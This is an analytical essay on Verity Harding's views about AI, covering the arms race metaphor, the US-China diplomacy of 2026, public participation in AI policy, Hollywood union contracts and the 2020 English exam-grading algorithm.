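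*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), offers a version of Harding's position that fits the events of 2026 better. Like her, they think people and institutions will largely decide what AI does to society, and they call for institutional reform. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap gives Harding's worry about trust a firmer basis than she gave it, because people who hear that AI has solved famous mathematical problems may well assume it can judge a court case.

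WIRED interviewed Harding at length in early June 2026, four months before OpenAI's mathematics release. The published interview is about the arms race and doesn't discuss extinction, so it doesn't show whether her view of that risk has changed.

### From "some truth to that" to a self-fulfilling prophecy

Harding's early answers about the arms race are mostly missing from the written record. She appeared on the Prof G Pod's March 2024 episode "Are We in an AI Arms Race?", but the episode description doesn't give her answer. A few days later she appeared on Crossing Channels with the former BBC technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones, the sociologist Gina Neff and the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg. They discussed whether nations competing for supremacy in AI could collaborate to slow dangerous developments. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Can governments regulate AI without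 stifling innovation?* (2024) records that the group stressed global collaboration, but doesn't separate her answers from the others'.

Shortly before the 2024 American election, Harding appeared on Baratunde Thurston's *Life with Machines* in an episode titled "Why AI Is NOT The Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *Democracy, A.I., Election, Oh My!*, Thurston said he and Harding had asked whether comparing AI with such weapons does more harm than good. The episode's title strongly suggests that the answer was yes, but his summary does not give Harding's reasoning.

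Harding's undated remark to The Bookseller is more equivocal than anything she has said since. She described the narrative that AI is an arms race that must be won, then said there was "some truth to that". In 2026 she held that this narrative is dangerous whether or not it was true at first. She told the BCG Henderson Institute that "we're making it true by using the analogy", and that in an arms race anything goes in pursuit of winning.

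In her essay for her project's anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, 2026), but she objects to treating the competition as a fight to the death. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she writes that leaders who believe they are in such a fight will refuse to slow down or help anybody else. She adds that there is no "finish line" after which a country has won.

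Harding gives her fullest account of the idea of an AI arms race in a WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026). She traces the idea to two groups. One sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that democracies should therefore control it. The other opposed regulation and found China a convenient bogeyman, because they could say that any new rule would help Beijing. She says ChatGPT then arrived when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine already had people thinking about borders and weapons, and the idea became accepted wisdom.

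Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears about an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Harding's own 2023 essay mentions Xi Jinping's ambition and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, both from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The arms race metaphor is therefore less likely to have created the rivalry, though it may have made it worse. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war who contributed to the anthology, argues that domestic pressures can lock states into such contests as firmly as any real strategic need. If he is right, changing how governments talk about AI would not be enough to end the rivalry.

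Harding and Hassabis agree that an AI race is dangerous. He told Axios in February 2025 that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, and that rules only work if most nations accept them (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Harding told Khalili that fierce competition and safe development could in principle coexist, but when he asked whether that was likely, she said only that the language of a race didn't help anybody plan calmly.

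Harding and Coxon may disagree about whether the race has a finish line. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that builds better AI. If that is possible, a country with a small lead could turn it into an enormous one, which would be something like a finish line. Harding's claim that nobody can win therefore depends partly on her doubts about superintelligence. People who fear extinction can support the same policy for a different reason, because they think the race could kill everyone, including whoever is ahead.

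### Middle powers

Harding proposes a coalition of middle powers, suggesting Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. By combining strengths such as India's scale, Britain's researchers and start-ups, and Canada's critical minerals, they would have more leverage than any of them has alone. Otherwise, she told WIRED, smaller countries will end up as "vassal states" that must choose a superpower, while governments take excessive control of AI at home.

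This argument works better for European and Asian governments than for Washington or Beijing. A coalition could form without the superpowers' permission and bargain over access and standards. But it couldn't by itself slow the most advanced American and Chinese laboratories, which are the ones that worry Coxon and Hubinger.

### Fear and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Harding prefers to compare AI to the space race, and her best example of cooperation is the Outer Space Treaty. But the treaty is partly a nuclear arms control agreement, and fear of nuclear war helped produce it. That is hard to reconcile with her view that fear makes people disengage, and none of the surviving interviews explores the tension.

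She might reply that leaders respond to fear differently from the public, or that fear of nuclear war was useful because the danger was real. The second reply is stronger, but it changes the argument. If well-founded fear can bring rivals together, the truth of extinction warnings matters more than their effect on the audience.

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave some support to the idea that alarm encourages diplomacy. In July, NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quoted the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, a noted China hawk, as saying that a treaty with China was "going to have to be on the table". *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) described a "frenzy of headlines about AI safety" two weeks before the presidents were due to meet. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported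 that after the summit the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The governments had planned the meeting before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused it, but the alarm didn't prevent them from talking.

The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* attributes such progress to self-interest, citing recent agreements on cybercrime and the oceans among states that agree on little else. Harding interprets the 1960s the same way. The United States and China kept competing while they talked, and in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

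The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. The Outer Space Treaty was binding, though it came more than three years after Kennedy offered a joint moon mission.

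## How did she think people without technical training could influence AI?

Harding thinks people can judge how society should use AI without knowing how it works. In the 1Password highlights that Marshall published, Harding said that everyone has a right to an opinion on AI and that technical knowledge makes it "no less or more valid". She blamed "gate-keeping" in the field for discouraging people from getting involved.

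Good Reading's *AI Needs You by Verity Harding* (2024), a review in an Australian books magazine, opens with a case that makes the claim easy to accept, because people can have a view on it without knowing how facial recognition works. A New York venue turned away a woman who had brought her young daughter to a concert, because facial recognition had identified her as a lawyer whose firm was suing the venue's owner.

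Harding has two arguments for listening to people like that woman. She told Fey that in a democracy you get a say whether or not you are a leading research scientist. On Aiming for the Moon she added that everybody is an expert in something, and that a brilliant computer scientist may know very little about courts, schools or hospitals. The argument from expertise explains why a hospital should consult its nurses before it buys an AI system, but not why nurses should have a say on facial recognition. That depends on the argument from democracy, which entitles people to be heard even though they may be wrong.

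### Marking essays and replacing judges

Bledsoe asked why anyone would want high school students or philosophy majors involved in a highly technical question. Harding answered with what she calls the socio-technical approach, which means judging a technology by its place in human life as well as by its performance. If a school wants AI to mark term papers, some people will say that's fine if the software does a good job, while others will say that a student who has worked hard on a paper wants to know that a human has read it. Testing how well the software marks can't settle that disagreement. Bledsoe, who was still at school, said he spent so much time on his papers that he wanted someone to "experience it with me".

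In her other example, a criminal court, Harding rejected the argument that AI should decide cases because it would be more neutral than a judge. She said that taking away somebody's life or liberty deserves a human interaction, based on centuries of law, and that "it doesn't matter whether the technology is accurate or not".

She thought people should decide what kind of society they want and then ask whether AI helps them get there. It often does. She was enthusiastic about programs that examine eye scans and mammograms. These programs might catch cancers earlier or check more images than people can, while doctors and nurses do the rest of their work.

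This way of thinking doesn't go out of date as AI gets better. Better models weaken the objection that AI makes too many mistakes to mark essays, but a student who wants a human reader will still want one even when the software marks perfectly.

The judge is a harder case because an innocent defendant cares a great deal about accuracy. Harding's argument would be stronger if she said that accuracy matters but isn't enough, because a court also owes a defendant reasons he can challenge and a person who answers for the decision. Even then, plenty of people would change their minds about the machine if human judges turned out to jail many more innocent people than it would. So whether AI should do a job depends partly on how accurately it can do it, and also on how well people do it now, since the alternative to AI marking, for example, may be a tired teacher with ninety papers to get through.

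Some choices also depend on facts that only a specialist is likely to find. The New York Review of Books describes an algorithm that steered more health care to white patients than to Black patients because it used what people paid for care as a measure of what they needed. Anyone can see that the result is unfair, but somebody had to examine the algorithm to find the cause. A layperson's opinion about what AI should be for is as good as an engineer's, but an opinion about how to achieve that purpose can be wrong. Harding told Fey that technical knowledge "sometimes" won't help people decide, which is easier to defend than the claim that it never makes an opinion more valid.

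### Divided countries and distrusted experts

Bledsoe then asked how this could work in the United States, where people had "a lot of deep-seated hate" for the other party. Harding agreed that polarisation made a political solution harder, but she would still like political leaders to seek consensus. Failing that, they could follow the model of the Warnock Committee and "almost outsource" the question to somebody neutral, who would bring trusted experts together to argue in good faith and write a report.

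Congress already tried something like this in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the country to win the technology competition with China. The commission was expert and bipartisan but hardly neutral in Harding's sense, and it endorsed the view of AI that she has since spent much of her time opposing.

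She could have questioned Bledsoe's premise. In a November 2023 Ipsos survey cited by The New York Review of Books, more than 70% of Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike, wanted standards to test AI and ensure its safety. In an earlier Ipsos poll, 83% did not trust AI companies to develop it responsibly. Ordinary Americans agreed about AI much more than about most things. The difficulty was getting Congress to act on that agreement, which a commission can't do because its recommendations still need votes.

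Bledsoe next asked about people who distrust experts, for whom an expert panel is not much use. He had been reading about vaccine hesitancy, and he said many Americans feel that experts don't represent them or are "after them".

Harding called it a very good point. Words are missing from the transcript here, but she seems to have said that people should talk to those they disagree with and stop questioning one another's motives. She then talked about exaggerated warnings about AI and the need for a calmer debate.

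That is decent advice, but it doesn't answer him. Conversation might make neighbours more civil, but it doesn't help a government decide whom to appoint or give a suspicious citizen a reason to accept the appointees' decisions. She also didn't say what makes people trust an expert, though she could have drawn on the Warnock Committee, whose chair was a philosopher with no stake in embryo research.

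A government could also give the job to ordinary people. In 2016 Ireland, which had fought over abortion for decades, set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge. The members heard from experts and campaigners and recommended liberalising the law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Such an assembly still depends on experts for information, but the experts don't make the decision. It is also closer to the inclusive consensus-building that Fernandez Rysavy (2025) admires in the book. Her *Review of AI Needs You* recommends the book to teachers for studying this alternative to a top-down approach.

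### Making rules without the government

Harding's other answer to polarisation was for people to form coalitions and agree rules among themselves, without politicians. She said others call this "permissionless policy making". The term echoes "permissionless innovation", a slogan for launching products without first asking a regulator. Here, the people affected by those products would have the same freedom to act without permission.

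Her first example was a group of head teachers deciding together how to deal with AI. School leaders in England had already done something very similar in May 2023, when Anthony Seldon, then head of Epsom College, and others announced their own body to advise schools on AI. They didn't trust technology companies to regulate themselves or the government to keep up.

She also pointed to Hollywood, where unions "negotiated directly" with the studios and settled some questions about AI. Her description is accurate but makes the process sound gentler than it was. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months from May 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for nearly four from July. Under the writers' contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, must tell them when material they receive came from AI, and can't treat AI output as a writer's work. The actors won rules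 on consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves.

The writers and actors had no training in machine learning, but they won these substantial gains because they could stop production and American labour law obliged the studios to bargain with their unions. A freelance copywriter who loses clients to ChatGPT has neither advantage. The contracts also bound only the studios that signed them, and the writers' contract left open whether anyone could train AI on their scripts. Permissionless policymaking works best for people who are already organised, and it can't do much about companies that aren't part of the negotiations.

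The socialist newspaper Morning Star complained that the book gives the labour movement "zero mentions" as a means of democratic involvement, and that Harding's "we" really means official society. This is slightly overstated, since the book does advise readers to join a union. But the lack of attention to unions is odd, because they are her best evidence that outsiders can change how an industry uses AI. British unions have pursued legislation as well as bargaining. Their national federation, the Trades Union Congress, has drafted an AI and employment bill that would also protect workers without a union.

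### The exam algorithm

Harding's favourite story about public influence is about the English teenagers who defeated a grading algorithm in August 2020. She told it to Bledsoe when he asked her advice for people his age, and it also appears in the book's conclusion. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams. She said officials took teachers' predicted grades and used an algorithm to lower them for students at underperforming schools.

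Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked schools to predict every student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger groups, it then largely ignored the predictions. It worked out a spread of grades from the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted it for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in order of rank. If a school hadn't produced a top grade in physics for years, its best physics student would struggle to get one, however good she was.

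Groups of about five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, because the statistics were useless for so few people, and groups of up to about fifteen got a mixture of teachers' grades and statistics. Private schools gained most, because teachers tend to grade generously and private schools tend to have small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with two points at state comprehensives.

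Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside Downing Street and the Department for Education, and four days after the results the government let them have their teachers' grades instead. Harding recalled that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had blamed a "rogue algorithm or something like this". He actually told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their results had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm".

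Johnson's phrase is even more useful to Harding than the one she remembered, because the formula had not mutated. Ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, and Ofqual designed a formula that achieved this. By that measure, it was accurate. The unfairness came from the choice of measure, which officials had made long before the computer produced any grades.

The government was under pressure from more than the protests. Scotland had dropped a similar system two days before the English results came out, Conservative MPs were complaining, and lawyers were preparing to go to court. People with technical training mattered too. In April the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two independent experts, but they refused to sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. Once Ofqual published the method, statisticians could explain to everyone else why small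 classes had done so well.

The case was also unusually easy to fight. Hundreds of thousands of families got the bad news on the same morning and could compare it with a teacher's prediction, and the government could reverse the decision in an afternoon. People rejected by a hiring program don't usually know one another or what the program did. The algorithm was a statistical formula and nothing like ChatGPT, but that hardly affects Harding's point. The teenagers showed that people who can't write an algorithm can get one withdrawn. Designing a better replacement was harder, and nobody had time to do it. With teachers' grades, the share of A and A* results rose from about a quarter to about 38%.

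### What she told people to do

Harding told Bledsoe's listeners to work out what they think of AI "before anybody else tells them", to read her book and others, and then to speak up, preferably together. In the book, she suggests writing to elected representatives, speaking to school officials and joining a union. On DataFramed, she also urged technologists to learn about politics, just as she wanted politicians to learn about technology. According to Chesterman, she concedes in the book that the technology industry is short of compromise, humility and "acceptance that your world view might not be correct".

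Her examples, Hollywood and the exam protests, suggest that people get results when they act together and can either withhold something or embarrass a minister. Neither example supports what she told Bledsoe, that "even one person alone can make an enormous difference".

Some readers complained that the book is mostly history, with little about solutions. They have a point, given the subtitle, *How We Can Change AI's Future and Save Our Own*. Harding would presumably reply that the history is her argument for how people can change AI's future.

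A more damaging objection is that Harding's historical examples show prominent individuals, rather than the public, directing technology. Chesterman calls the space race, IVF and the internet "curious examples" for an argument about wider public participation, and finds a strong thread of the "great man of history" in the book. Three American presidents make the space race a success, Warnock and Margaret Thatcher rescue embryo research, and Al Gore, then a senator, dominates much of the account of the early internet. One lesson Harding draws is the need for "powerful political leadership", which a reader cannot provide by writing to a school. Fernandez Rysavy, however, sees the same three cases as collaborations among many groups. Both readings are partly right, but the exam protest, which Harding leaves for the conclusion, fits the book's title better than any of the three cases.

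Even the critics mostly liked her message. Chesterman found her most compelling when she argued that the future can't be left to innovators and disruptors. The Morning Star said that getting involved is "exactly what we should be doing". The New York Review of Books called the book eminently readable and said it argued "perhaps a bit too hopefully" that things could go differently.

### On the radio, and in the newsletter

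Harding gave interviews to the BBC and LBC in January 2025, when the British government was making AI a priority. The screenshot Formation Advisory uses to illustrate her interview on Radio 4's PM is dated 14 January, the day after Keir Starmer launched his AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build more computing capacity and spread AI through public services. The plan was probably the subject of at least the PM interview.

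Harding's newsletter better shows how her thinking about public influence has developed. In *Does AI have a 'cool' problem?* (May 2026), she asked why young people and artists dislike AI and whether it matters. She cited polling in which 26% of Americans felt positive about AI, while its net favourability among Generation Z was minus 44. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because net favourability subtracts the share who feel negative. She also described a graduation speaker in Florida who couldn't understand why students booed every time she mentioned AI.

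Harding lists serious reasons for the hostility, including jobs, the environment and what students have seen of AI in their own education. She thinks AI is also disliked because it is uncool. Companies have to boast constantly to attract money and staff, and the people most visibly using AI are old. A reader replied in the comments that for some young people the objection is deeply political and concerns power and the use of artists' work without consent.

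In the post, Harding says companies care what people think of them because they want customers and talented employees, a kind of influence she hardly mentions in her interviews. She credits Anthropic with understanding this, and describes a New York pop-up shop where it invited people to read and drink coffee in a "zero slop zone". OpenAI, by contrast, closed Sora, its AI video feed, which was expensive and had too few users. People who ignored Sora had some effect on its closure without joining anything or writing to anyone.

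But she also notes that adoption is growing even among the groups most hostile to AI, and that young people use it because "they have to". This is much gloomier than what she told Bledsoe about the "huge amount of power" teenagers have. She ends by saying that the technology billionaires can't buy cool, and asks whether this matters "when you can buy everything else".
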